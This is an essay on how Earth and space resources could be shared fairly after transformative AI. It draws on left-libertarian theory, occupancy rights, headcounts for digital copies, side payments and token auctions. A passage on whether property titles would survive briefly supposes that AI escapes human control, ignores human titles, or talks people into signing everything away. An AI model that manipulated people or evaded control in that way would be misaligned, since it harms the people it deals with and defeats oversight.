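The American economist Henry George argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that people own what they make, but nobody made the land, so landowners should pay the community a tax on the value of the land alone. Left-libertarians believe that people have strong rights over their own bodies and labour, and equal claims to nature. *Left-libertarianism*, a primer on the school, lists George and Thomas Paine among its forerunners.

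Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, points out that everything people make ultimately comes from natural materials, so someone can rightfully own a table only if somebody rightfully took the wood. If takers must leave enough and as good for others, and all of nature already has owners, each person is entitled to an equal share of its value. Owners should then pay that value into a global fund, which everyone shares equally.

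Suppose ten people live in a world whose only natural resource is a valley worth 100, and one of them owns it. The owner pays 100 into a fund that is split equally, so everyone, including the owner, gets 10 back. The owner has the valley but 90 less in money, so all ten are 10 better off than if there were no valley. Steiner regards the payment as redress, not charity, because the owner keeps others away from something they were equally free to use.

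Under this rule, the first owners of Alpha Centauri could keep it if they paid everyone else for their share of its value. Earth's residents would find the rule much harder to accept. If a billion newly rich people wanted to live in one Greek valley, land there would become far more expensive, and a family that had farmed there for generations might owe more than it could pay. The fund would reduce this burden, since the family would also receive an equal share of what every other owner paid in. People with land of average value would pay nothing overall, but those on the most desirable coasts might still have to sell and leave.

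Otsuka's standard is more demanding. People may take natural resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to acquire a share that makes the same level of welfare possible. Otsuka imagines an island where disabled people own the beaches and able-bodied people own the farmland, so the farmers trade food for access to the sea. A less demanding standard is that a division be *envy-free*, which economists define as nobody preferring another person's share to their own.

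Otsuka wants to compensate people for disabilities, but measuring shares of Earth by welfare could have odd results. Someone who could be happy only on a Greek island might be entitled to more of the planet than someone who could be just as happy in orbit.

*Libertarianism without inequality* (2003), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, raises a practical objection to Otsuka's standard. With a fixed standard like Nozick's, people can take and trade things without asking anyone's permission. To meet Otsuka's, they would need to know far more about everyone else, including how many people there are and what would make them happy. This is a serious difficulty for a pioneer fencing a field, but it matters less for Alpha Centauri, because there is only one such system to give out and there would be years to ask people what they want.

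A critic in the *Mises Review* complains that Otsuka leaves able-bodied people with very little real self-ownership, since those who control the other resources could dictate terms to them. This objection would be powerful in a poor world, but it is much weaker if everyone has a generous share of energy and matter and nobody has to accept terms in order to eat. The same critic notes that Otsuka lets people hold natural resources only for life and not bequeath them, though if medicine ended ageing, a lifetime lease on a valley might last thousands of years.

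### Common ownership

The political philosopher Mathias Risse agrees that nobody made the Earth, but doesn't conclude that everyone should have an equal share of it. In *Original Ownership of the Earth* (2008), he defends in secular terms the old idea that the Earth belongs to humanity collectively. The core of his view is that co-owners should have "an equal opportunity to satisfy their basic needs" as far as this depends on what they own together (quoted in Olsthoorn, *Common ownership of the earth and the social contract*). In *Who Should Shoulder the Burden?* (2008), Risse applies this view to climate change. He concludes that it doesn't support an equal allowance per head, and that costs should fall on those who pollute and those who can afford to pay.

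Stilz (2014), in *On Collective Ownership of the Earth*, explains that where there is no property law, everyone has a natural right to use what they need. People may fence off more than that, but others are free to take the excess. Property systems set up by states are legitimate only if everyone can still meet their basic needs, by using the Earth or in other ways.

Those other ways would become much easier to provide after transformative AI. If habitats gave everyone food, shelter and medical care, the present owners could keep the whole Earth and still meet Risse's condition. Nobody needs Alpha Centauri to survive, so extending the view to other stars would put few limits on whoever took that system. But Alpha Centauri has no property law either. Settlers could keep others out and newcomers could seize the system without either group doing wrong, which is a good reason to agree on rules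 before anyone arrives.

Stilz doubts that Risse is describing ownership. If someone owns a house and backyard under New Jersey law, it is hard to see in what sense humanity owns them too. Risse could drop the word "ownership" and still hold that every system of property must guarantee a minimum. That minimum is worth having, but it doesn't help decide who should get the Aegean coast when everybody is rich.

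### The people who live there

None of these theories attaches much importance to who lives in a place. Nozick challenges anyone who thinks residents jointly own their region to explain why they have rights there that people living elsewhere do not. Anna Stilz answers in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) that residents have built their lives around the place. Their work, friendships, religion and daily habits depend on being able to stay. Removing them takes much of this away at once, even if they get equally good land elsewhere. She concludes that they have a *right of occupancy*, a right to go on living there, provided they did not get the place by wrongfully pushing others out.

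This right protects tenants as well as landlords, and gives nothing to an absentee owner. It also covers less than full ownership. A family may have a right to stay in its valley without having a right to take the oil beneath it or keep visitors off the hills. A right of occupancy could therefore correct the harshest result of Steiner's fund. The farmers in the Greek valley could stay however much their land was worth, and would pay into the fund only if they sold it or rented it out.

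Nobody lives at Alpha Centauri, so nobody has a right of occupancy there. Within a generation of settlement, the settlers' children would have one, because they would have built their lives there without wronging anyone. People who want to share the system widely would have to agree on the terms before the first families moved in.

On Earth, a right of occupancy fits the claims of indigenous peoples better than Locke's theory does. Locke thought a deer belonged to the hunter who killed it, but he described uncultivated land as waste and suggested that a newcomer could plant in "some inland vacant places of America". A right of occupancy does not depend on ploughing, because hunting grounds, burial places and sacred mountains can be as central to people's lives as farms. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) likewise opposes removing them from their lands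 by force.

Many indigenous peoples no longer live on their land, however, because settlers drove them out. If the right belonged only to current residents, conquerors could gain it just by staying long enough. Defenders of occupancy reply that the wrongdoers themselves gain no right, and that exiles keep theirs while the place remains central to their way of life, as the Black Hills of South Dakota are for the Sioux. The settlers' grandchildren may also have a right to stay, since they didn't take the land themselves and know no other home. Both groups would then have a claim, and neither could simply tell the other to leave. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that old claims can fade as later generations build their lives elsewhere. But if claims fade, governments have a reason to delay, which is a strong argument for settling claims early.

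People can also have a stake in a place where no one has ever lived. Silk (2024), in *Should Space Belong to Everyone?*, mentions that the Navajo strongly oppose leaving human remains on the Moon. Neither occupancy nor Locke's argument from labour can support this objection. But a ban on lunar burials would satisfy it without giving the Navajo ownership of the Moon, and would be only a small burden on other people.

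### Who gets counted

Any rule that gives shares to individuals needs a *headcount*, meaning a list of who is entitled to a share and a rule for deciding who is on it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that everyone alive during the transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) should get some of the benefits. Their main reason is that everyone will bear the risk. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI could die if the transition goes badly, so fairness requires that she gain something if it goes well.

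Generosity would also cost little. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. Even people who cared only slightly about strangers might agree to that. The same reasoning supports giving everyone a generous share of the stars, but it is much weaker for Earth, because there is a fixed amount of it to share.

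The argument from risk covers only people born before the danger has passed, since anyone born later never faced it. The argument for equal shares also covers later generations, because a child born in 2100 and a person alive today both did nothing to create the Earth.

Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, work out how latecomers could get their shares. If ten people divide resources worth 90, each may hold 9. If 20 more people then appear without anyone having chosen to create them, each person's share falls to 3, and the original ten must give up the excess or pay for it. But if two people hold 30 each and one of them decides to have a child, cutting all three shares to 20 would be unfair to the other person, who had no part in the decision. The parent therefore owes the child 30, which is everything the parent has.

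This is very hard on parents, and it doesn't fully protect bystanders. With two children, the parent would owe 60 and have only 30. Steiner and Vallentyne think other people must provide what parents cannot, so the bystander would still lose out.

Digital minds might multiply too quickly for societies to adjust, as they can to the slower growth of human families. Bostrom and colleagues expect that some digital minds could have moral status and that copying them could be fast and cheap. A copy of a person would start with the same memories but would then lead its own life. If leading a life is enough to give a human a claim, being a duplicate is a poor reason to deny the copy one. Identical twins, for example, each get their own vote.

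Copying would quickly make a rule of equal shares per person unworkable. If one person and their copies doubled in number every day, there would be 8.6 billion of them after 33 days, slightly more than the rest of humanity. They would be entitled to half of Earth, and everyone else's share of the land would fall from 1.8 hectares to 0.9. Even if each person's share began at 2.4 billion stars, it would shrink to about one after 64 days of doubling. If the copies were as efficient as human brains, they could all run on a millionth of the Sun's output.

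At a Foresight Institute seminar on property in space, James Bennett, a consultant to space companies, argued that a dividend from public resources would need a single headcount taken at one moment, because otherwise people would exploit it by having more children or migrating. Bennett also gave the example of countries dividing up radio bands with one slot each, which gave small nations large amounts of bandwidth that they could sell. Equal shares can still be unfair if the count uses the wrong units.

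A single count would leave out everyone born later. Under the UN's projection, if the count took place in 2026, at least 1.7 billion people alive in 2058 would have no share of their own.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest two other approaches. One is to require anyone who wants to create a mind to first set aside enough resources to give it a good life. The other, for voting rights, is to have creators share their votes with those they create, so that each "clan" keeps the same total. The table applies these ideas to land, using an example in which ten people share 100 hectares equally and one of them then wants to make ten copies of themselves.

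| Rule | Each of the other nine people | The copier and the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone again | 5 hectares | 5 hectares each, 55 in total |
| Count once, before the copying | 10 hectares | 10 for the original, none for the copies |
| Divide the original share within the clan | 10 hectares | 0.9 hectares each |
| Give each new mind a full share in advance | 10 hectares | One copy gets 10, and the original has nothing left to make another |

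The best rule for copies seems to be that they divide the original person's share among themselves. People who want to copy themselves can agree to this beforehand, and every copy will remember having agreed. Children can't agree before they exist, and a child with nine siblings shouldn't have a much smaller claim than an only child. Children could instead get their shares from a reserve. That is easy with stars, if 99% of the reachable galaxies remain free. With Earth, a reserve for children would mean nobody could keep their whole share forever.

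The exception for children would need limits too, or people would make slightly altered copies and call them children. Bostrom and colleagues would allow some births without an endowment if the population grew no faster than the economy. This wouldn't protect shares of Earth, because Earth doesn't grow. Someone could also exploit a rule that equalised welfare, like Otsuka's, by designing minds that were miserable anywhere except on Earth.

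Copies might also take over whatever body makes the rules. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a democracy that could contain digital voters would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let people buy political power by copying themselves. Restricting creation seems the least bad option, but someone would have to enforce the restriction everywhere, including around other stars.

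### Would today's titles survive?

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that if machines replace all human labour and property rights endure, nearly all income will go to whoever owns the machines. Without heavy taxes on wealth or inheritance, some families could eventually own galaxies while others own almost nothing.

Critics think it naive to expect property rights to endure. A title is an entry in a database, and it has value only because a state will enforce it. An AI more powerful than any state could ignore the title. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on such titles to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. The Aztecs were rich in gold, but better-armed Spaniards took it. AIs might respect each other's property to avoid fighting, but not ours. Even an AI that obeyed the letter of the law might talk people into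 signing everything away.

People who think property rights could survive accept that human titles would be worthless if AI escaped human control. But they argue that if developers manage to build AI that follows their instructions, they will probably tell it to obey the law and serve customers. Governments and companies would want to keep the legal system that made them powerful, and would have little time to design another. A chief executive who tried to seize everything would need help from many employees, and some of them would probably quit or warn the authorities. Critics answer that new technologies have often helped new elites push aside old ones, and that a group in control of very capable AI would need few allies.

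Neither side has much evidence about how likely humans are to stay in control. But owners have sometimes lost everything when power changed hands, so it would be unwise to plan how to share Earth as if present titles were permanent.

Even if today's titles could survive, it is not obvious that they should. One reason to keep them, according to Bostrom and colleagues, is that people can make agreements and insure one another against an uncertain future only if they expect institutions to last. A sudden change in ownership could also leave a few people with almost everything. Some people see nothing wrong with one person owning the Andromeda galaxy if everyone else has a long, comfortable and secure life. The best reply is that great wealth can buy power over others, which would make their lives less secure. But existing wealth is a poor guide to who deserves a galaxy, since much of it would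 depend on who happened to own shares in the right AI company at the right time.

The case for keeping existing ownership is much stronger for homes on Earth than for stars, because people have made plans around their homes that confiscation would ruin, while hardly anyone has made plans around owning a star. A share in an AI company is a claim on the company's profits, and the company does not own any stars. Letting shareholders use those profits to buy stars would create new property and distribute it according to wealth, which respect for existing titles does not require.

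## Can people who miss out be compensated?

However people settle the competing claims to Earth, some will get a home there and others won't. Economists usually solve this kind of problem with a *side payment*, which is something divisible given to those who did not get an indivisible good. For example, one heir might keep the family house and buy out the others. For Earth, the obvious side payment is galaxies, since more than two are within reach for every living person.

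### How side payments work

The usual standard is that the division be envy-free, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's share. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have 30 galaxies and one home on Earth to divide. Ana thinks the home is worth 9 galaxies, Ben 6 and Chloe 3. They start with 10 galaxies each, then Ana takes the home and gives Ben and Chloe 2.5 galaxies each.

| | Gets | Value of own bundle | Value of the best other bundle |
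|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The home and 5 galaxies | 14 | 12.5 |
| Ben | 12.5 galaxies | 12.5 | 11 |
| Chloe | 12.5 galaxies | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Ana could give up anything from 4 to 6 galaxies in total. If she gave up fewer than 4, Ben would prefer her bundle to his own, and if she gave up more than 6, she would prefer his. But the home has to go to Ana. If Ben had it, he would be content only if Ana had at most 6 more galaxies than he did, and she would be content only if she had at least 9 more.

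The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1983 that whenever each person gets one indivisible good and some money, any envy-free division is also efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. In 1991 Ahmet Alkan, Gabrielle Demange and David Gale showed that an envy-free division always exists if there is enough money. They also considered how to choose among the many that usually exist, for instance by favouring whoever is worst off.

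Few people could say how many galaxies a home is worth to them. In "Rental Harmony" (1999), the mathematician Francis Su described a method that only requires people to choose between options. It works like this for three housemates who must split the rent on three different rooms.

1. Draw a triangle in which every point represents one way of splitting the rent. At each corner of the triangle, one room costs the full rent and the other two are free.
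2. Cut the triangle into many small ones, and write a housemate's name at every corner so that each small triangle has all three names.
3. At each corner, ask the housemate named there which room they would take at those prices.
4. Find a small triangle where the three housemates chose three different rooms.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller triangles, until the prices at the three corners are practically the same.

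A theorem that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 guarantees that step 4 will succeed if the housemates' answers follow a certain pattern along the edges of the big triangle. Su gets this pattern by assuming that people always prefer a free room to one they have to pay for. The assumption fails for someone who would pay the full rent for the best room rather than take another for free.

All these results depend on a similar assumption, that some payment is large enough to make up for not getting the good. This is reasonable for housemates, who can always use more money.

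### When more galaxies add nothing

It is much less reasonable to assume this about people who already have a generous share. To see why, write the earlier toy formula for satisfaction more generally, with x now counting galaxies:

s(x) = Sx/(x + k)

where S is the ceiling and k is the number of galaxies that takes them halfway there. Let a home on Earth add v on top. Someone who gives up the home needs enough extra galaxies to raise their satisfaction by v. But no number of galaxies can raise it past S, so they can be compensated only if v is smaller than the room they have left:

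v < S − s(x) = Sk/(x + k)

The room left shrinks as x grows. With S = 100, k = 1 and x = 99, satisfaction from galaxies is 99 and the room left is 1. No number of extra galaxies can then compensate someone for missing out on a home on Earth that they value at 5, even though the home would add only about a twentieth to their satisfaction.

The table shows how this person's prices change as they get richer.

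| Galaxies held | Room left | Least they would accept to give up the home | Most they would pay to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.2 galaxies | 0.2 galaxies |
| 9 | 10 | 10 galaxies | 3.3 galaxies |
| 18 | 5.3 | 361 galaxies | 9.3 galaxies |
| 99 | 1 | No number is enough | 83 galaxies |

The starting point matters more as people get richer. If each person has one galaxy, it makes little difference who has the home first, since they can trade afterwards at a price that suits both. If each has 99 galaxies, whoever has the home keeps it, even if someone else wants it more. A holder who values the home at only 0.5 would need another 100 galaxies to part with it, but a buyer who values it at 5 would pay no more than 83.

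The result comes from algebra and hasn't been observed, but economists have long known that buying and selling prices can diverge in this way. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that when a good has no close substitute, the least people would accept to give it up can be far more than the most they would pay for it, and can even be infinite. A 2002 review of 45 studies by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found that people asked for about three times as much to give up ordinary goods as they would pay for them, and about ten times as much for public goods such as clean air and wildlife. The people in these studies had only ordinary wealth, so a ceiling on satisfaction can't have produced the gap.

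The most questionable assumption is that v stays the same however rich a person is. If people want Earth for comfort and scenery, then Earth and galaxies satisfy the same wants, and their combined value to a person has a single ceiling. Someone at 99% of that ceiling would hardly notice losing Earth, and the problem would go away. The derivation applies to people who want Earth for something that galaxies can't supply, such as living where their family has always lived. For them v could be large, and it wouldn't shrink as they got richer.

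### Making the winner pay

Even when galaxies can't compensate the losers, an envy-free division may still be possible, because making the winner poorer can also stop people from envying them. Suppose three people have 99 galaxies each, and each would get 5 points from the one home on Earth. If the winner hands over about 82.5 galaxies and the other two split them equally, all three end up with about 99.3 points and nobody envies anyone.

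This seems to achieve little. The winner loses almost 5 points compared with getting the home for free, and the other two gain 0.3 each. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many see nothing good in making one person worse off when it barely helps anyone else.

With billions of people, side payments would reduce envy mainly by leaving the winner with less, even if everyone still wanted more stars. If Ana gave up 9 galaxies for a home and everyone alive shared them equally, each person would get about 100 stars. That is tiny compared with the 240 billion stars in an equal share of the reachable galaxies, so if people stopped envying Ana, it would only be because she had given up so much.

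There are still two good reasons to charge the winner. A high price discourages people who want Earth only a little, so the homes go to those who care about them most. And the galaxies the winner gives up could go into the reserve for later generations, or to someone who would make good use of them, rather than to people who already have plenty.

Some people can't be fully compensated. If v is more than S, a person would rather live on Earth with nothing else than own the whole reachable universe but have to live elsewhere. If two such people want the same home, the one who misses out will envy the other however the galaxies are divided.

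### Trading with people who always want more

Side payments work much better when some people's wants don't level off. Suppose Emil owns a home on Earth and 99 galaxies. He wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people, so each galaxy is worth one point to him however many he has, and the home is worth 30 points. Dara also has 99 galaxies, but her satisfaction follows the formula above and she values a home on Earth at 5 points.

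Emil will sell for anything over 30 galaxies, and Dara will pay up to 83. At a price of 60, Emil gains 30 points and Dara gains 3.5, although she gives up most of her share of the universe. If many people are like each of them, free trade would tend to move Earth to people like Dara and distant space to people like Emil, which both groups would prefer.

The trade depends on Emil owning the home first. If Dara had owned it, nothing Emil could offer would have persuaded her to sell. So trade would help only as many people like Dara as there are homes owned by people like Emil. That number may be small, because the families who now live in the most beautiful valleys probably don't want galaxies very much.

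Another option is to compensate people with something else that is scarce. Someone who misses out on Earth might be happy with a place on the first ship to Alpha Centauri, because it satisfies a want that neither Earth nor ordinary galaxies can. But there are very few such places, so this could compensate only a small number of people.

### The Black Hills

The best-known case of people refusing compensation for land is that of the Sioux and the Black Hills of South Dakota, and their refusal has nothing to do with being too rich to need the money. The United States recognised the hills as part of the Sioux reservation in the Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868), but Congress took them in 1877, after prospectors found gold there. The treaty required three quarters of the adult Sioux men to agree to any sale, and only about a tenth had signed.

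In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of about $105 million for the Black Hills, which the US had taken in 1877. The award was $17.1 million for the land plus 5% simple interest for each year since then. The Sioux tribes have refused the money, even though some of their reservations are among the poorest places in the country. It has stayed in a government account, where it had grown to more than $1 billion by 2011 and, according to press reports, has since grown to close to $2 billion. About 170,000 Americans identified themselves as Sioux in the 2010 census, so $2 billion would come to roughly $12,000 each.

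In the formula, people with so little would have plenty of room left, so they should be easy to compensate. But the Sioux may believe that nobody should exchange the hills for money at all. "The Black Hills are not for sale" has been their slogan for decades.

But the Sioux may be refusing for other reasons. Accepting the money would end their legal claim to the land, and they may reasonably hope to do better. The award may also be far too small. In 2012 several Sioux tribes raised $9 million to buy 1,942 acres at Pe' Sla, a sacred site in the hills. At that price per acre, the 7.3 million acres that Congress took would cost about $34 billion. Most of the land is less important to the Sioux than Pe' Sla, so this estimate is probably too high, but it is 17 times what the government is offering.

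The case shows that people can turn down a great deal of money for more than 40 years, even when they badly need it, though it doesn't prove that no sum would be enough. The purchase of Pe' Sla also shows that people who refuse to sell land may be willing to spend money to get it back.

Offering more compensation can even make things worse. In a study published in 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees how they would react to various peace deals. Those who regarded the land or the right of return as sacred were angrier when a deal included money for their side, and less angry when the other side made a painful symbolic concession, such as giving up a sacred claim of its own. The deals were hypothetical, but the results suggest that an apology, or a say in how a place is run, might sometimes reduce anger when a payment wouldn't.

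Returning some of the land might have worked in the Black Hills. In the 1980s Senator Bill Bradley proposed a bill to give back 1.3 million acres of federal land there while leaving private homes alone. Many Sioux supported it, but Congress never passed it.

### Selling galaxies for property on Earth

Side payments are worth something only if people can trade them, and the most controversial trade is giving up a claim to space resources for property on Earth. One detailed plan that would allow this is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the epilogue, people receive claims to space resources that they may exchange for assets on Earth. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in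 his blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the group kept this material out of the main text because it worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

The case for allowing sales is that they make trades like Dara and Emil's possible. Someone who has no use for 2.4 galaxies but would love a house by the sea is better off if they can swap one for the other.

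Critics object that the people with the most property on Earth would end up owning most of space, because even if everyone started with equal claims, the rich could buy far more of them. Whoever was rich when AI arrived could stay far richer than everyone else for as long as there are stars, and could use that wealth to rewrite the laws in their favour. If people expect this, they also have a strong reason to grab as much as possible now, and to resist any safety measure that might delay their gains.

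The usual argument is that people who miss out would still be very rich. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander jokes that if a few oligarchs capture everything, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in a galaxy that belongs to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. That life may be comfortable, but it depends on the oligarchs' generosity.

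Some critics answer that more galaxies would give people more years of life, which they would never tire of. Someone with a thousand galaxies has a thousand times as much energy as someone with one, and so could live about a thousand times longer. This is true, but such long lives are hard to reason about. The universe is only about 10^10 years old, and the hydrogen in one star like the Sun, burned only as needed, could supply a million watts for more than 10^31 years. I doubt many people with that long ahead of them would feel poor because someone else had more. Inequality of power seems a much better reason to worry.

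### What happened in Russia

Russia tried something like this in 1992, when the government began giving nearly every citizen a voucher that they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Prices were rising by more than 2,000% a year and many people needed cash, so they sold, often for the equivalent of $4 to $20. At $10 each, the 148 million vouchers were together worth about $1.5 billion. Within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry.

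The vouchers were only one cause. Managers gained control of many companies by buying shares from their workers. Some of the largest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995 and 1996, which a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented. The government borrowed from a few well-connected banks and let them take stakes in oil and metal companies when it didn't repay the loans.

People selling galaxies would also be in a much stronger position than the Russians were. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the scenario, a "citizen's dividend" rises from $25,000 a year per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, so nobody would have to sell in order to eat. But they might know as little about what they were selling as the Russians did. Hardly any Russians could tell what a share in a gas company would be worth in ten years, and the value of a galaxy in a billion years is much harder to predict.

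### Could anyone afford to buy up the universe?

There may not be enough wealth on Earth to buy many claims. All the world's assets were worth roughly $500 trillion in early 2026. That is $25,000 for each of 20 billion galaxies, or $60,000 for each person's share. If people refused to sell their share for less than $1 million, all those assets would be enough to buy out only 6% of them.

However, this assumes that people would hold out for a high price, and people whose wants can be fully satisfied have little reason to. After selling 99% of their 2.4 galaxies, a person would still have 2.4 billion stars. If most people felt this way, the price could fall to a few hundred dollars a galaxy. At $250, 1% of the world's assets would buy every reachable galaxy. Elon Musk's fortune of $432 billion would buy about 9% of them at that price, but less than 0.1% at $25,000 a galaxy.

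So the satiation that makes it so hard to compensate people for losing Earth would also make galaxies very cheap. I think this is the best argument against unrestricted sales. People would sell things they rightly consider useless to them, and hardly anyone would notice the loss, but together they could hand control of almost everything to a few buyers.

According to the essay *dos capital*, investors will end up owning galaxies only if property rights last, there is little redistribution, and humans remain the main owners of capital and keep investing sensibly in a world of far more capable minds. Buyers may also worry that a later government will cancel sales that look unfair. A bank bought the oil company Yukos cheaply in the Russian scheme of 1995. Yukos lost its main oilfields in a forced sale in 2004, after its owner fell out with the government.

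Someone would also have to enforce the claims, or buyers could lose their galaxies to settlers. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a proposal from the scenario's supplement on space to put a superintelligent guard on every ship to stop settlers from seizing what belongs to others.

### Shares that nobody can sell

One proposal is to ban sales completely. Everyone would get a share of space that they could use however they liked but never sell, lease for a thousand years or borrow against. Similarly, Americans can't sign away their future Social Security benefits, and nearly every country bans selling organs.

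Alaska is a closer example. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives with about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, most of which went to new corporations owned by Native shareholders. The shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years. As the ban neared its end, many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land, so Congress extended it indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. The ban kept the land under Native ownership, but people born after the 1971 law passed got no shares unless they inherited them, received them as gifts or a corporation voted to issue them new ones.

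A temporary ban on sales might only delay the problem. From 1887 the US government divided many reservations into family plots, which the owners generally couldn't sell for 25 years. Once the restrictions ended, often early, Native owners lost about 27 million acres. They sold many of those acres for too little, or lost them because they couldn't pay their taxes.

A permanent ban would stop Dara from ever trading her galaxies for Emil's house, even though he would use the galaxies and she would not. If many people are like them, the ban would leave a great deal of space with owners who have no plans for it, and many houses with owners who would rather have something else.

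A better rule would let people sell most of their share but not all, and would limit how much any one buyer can own. If everyone had to keep at least 1%, nobody could end up with fewer than 2.4 billion stars, and Dara could still buy her house. The limit on buyers matters more, because the danger is that a few people will own nearly everything. People like Emil would lose out once they reached the limit, but they could still persuade other owners to use their galaxies in the same way.

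None of these rules would create more room on Earth. If a billion people offered their galaxies for the same few million houses by the sea, the price would rise until most of them gave up. The gains would go to the present owners, especially those with a lot of land. This is one reason to consider selling places on Earth for special tokens given to everyone in equal numbers, instead of for galaxies or money.

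## Would an auction be fair?

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described tokens of this kind in a 1981 essay, "Equality of Resources". Shipwrecked people wash up on an uninhabited island with plenty to live on, and rescue is unlikely for many years. They agree that none of them has a prior right to anything there. An auctioneer gives each person the same number of clamshells and sells the whole island for shells. Anyone can ask to split a lot, such as a field, into smaller ones. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer, but people can still change their minds and ask for another round. The auction ends when nobody would swap their bundle for anyone else's.

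Giving everyone an identical share would be simpler than an auction, but some things can't be divided, and identical shares can still be unfair. Dworkin imagines someone trading everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then dividing these equally. Nobody envies anyone else's share, but the result is unfair to anyone who hates plovers' eggs. Giving everyone 1.8 hectares of average land would have the same fault.

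### What makes the price fair

The auction passes the envy test because the budgets are equal. If everyone has 100 clamshells and faces the same prices, anyone who didn't buy the beach could have, but preferred to buy something else. If one person has 1,000, the others may well prefer that person's bundle, which they couldn't afford.

Dworkin also thought that a share should be measured by what other people give up when one person has it. Pomona College's course notes *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* call this argument surprising, because people usually blame markets for inequality and Dworkin uses one to define equality. In his auction, someone who could be happy only on a Greek island gets the same budget as everyone else and can spend all of it on land there, whereas Otsuka's welfare standard might give them extra land.

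The *second-price rule*, which the economist William Vickrey proposed in 1961, fits this idea well. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The winner therefore pays what the good was worth to the runner-up.

Under this rule, people also can't do better than to bid what a home is worth to them. Suppose a home is worth 50 tokens to Farid. If the highest rival bid is 30, he gets the home for 30 whether he bids 40 or 50, so bidding low gains him nothing. If the highest rival bid is 45, bidding 40 loses him a home he could have had for 45. Bidding 60 instead of 50 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60, and then he pays more than the home is worth to him. With 1,000 identical homes and one home per person, the same reasoning applies if every winner pays the 1,001st-highest bid.

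Now suppose Farid's only rival is Greta, who is much richer but wants the home less. She would give up a tenth of her wealth for it, and he would give up half of his. In the second auction, each has 100 tokens, which they could also spend on other scarce goods, and each would give up the same fraction of their tokens as of their wealth.

| | Greta | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $20 million | $1 million |
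| Bid in money | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Result | Wins and pays $500,000 | Gets nothing |
| Tokens | 100 | 100 |
| Bid in tokens | 10 | 50 |
| Result | Keeps 100 tokens | Wins and pays 10 tokens |

In the first auction, Greta gets the home for 2.5% of her fortune. In the second, Farid gets it and nobody envies anyone else. Greta values the home at 10 tokens, so she has no reason to prefer Farid's home and 90 tokens to her own 100 tokens.

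Any price from 10 to 50 tokens would pass the envy test, so the test can't be used to choose the fairest. A higher price is worse for Farid but better for everyone else if the tokens he spends go back to the public.

Token bids also don't show whether one person wants something more than another person does. Greta may want the home as much as Farid does but bid only 10 because she wants a place on an early starship even more. Farid still has the better claim in Dworkin's sense, since Greta would rather spend her tokens on something else. But the auction doesn't show that he will be happier there than she would have been.

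### When prices do worse than rationing

Economists have worked out when prices get things to the people who need them most. Weitzman's *Is the price system or rationing more effective…* (1977) compared selling a scarce good at the market price with giving everyone the same amount.

Suppose an old city has room for people to stay an average of ten days a year each. If everyone had the same income, half would choose 14 days and half 6, which Weitzman treats as the ideal. But half of each group is rich and half is poor.

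| | Ideal | Equal rations | Sold for money | Sold for equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and keen | 14 days | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Rich, less keen | 6 days | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Poor and keen | 14 days | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Poor, less keen | 6 days | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Rationing comes closer to the ideal than selling for money, missing it by 4 days per person instead of 6. When the days are sold, rich people who don't much care for the city get 12 days, while poor people who love it get 8.

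Weitzman's general result is that the advantage of prices over equal rations is

V(need) − (Bp)² × V(m)

where V is the variance, or average squared distance from the mean. Need is how many days more or less than average a person would want at equal incomes, and m is how much an extra dollar matters to them, scaled to average 1. B is how strongly demand responds to the price, and p is the price that clears the market. In the example Bp is 10, and m is 0.4 for the rich and 1.6 for the poor, so the result is 16 − 100 × 0.36 = −20. Prices do better when wants differ widely, and rationing does better when incomes do.

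If everyone had the same number of tokens and a token mattered equally to all of them, V(m) would be zero, and prices would work better than equal rations whenever people's wants differed at all. Equal budgets don't quite guarantee that a token matters equally to everyone, because someone who wants only one thing will spend tokens on it more freely than someone who wants five.

Weitzman leaves out what happens to the money buyers pay, and admits that this "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". If the city shared this money equally, the poor might prefer their share to the extra days.

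*Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources* (Condorelli, 2013) analyses how an official should allocate a limited number of identical objects to the people with the best claim when the official can see only how much each person is willing to pay. If people who would pay more have better claims on average, the official should sell the objects. If they have worse claims, the official would like to favour low bidders, but then everyone would bid low, so the best option is to ignore the bids and use a lottery or a priority list based on things the official can check. This works only if recipients cannot resell, because otherwise the objects will end up with the highest bidders.

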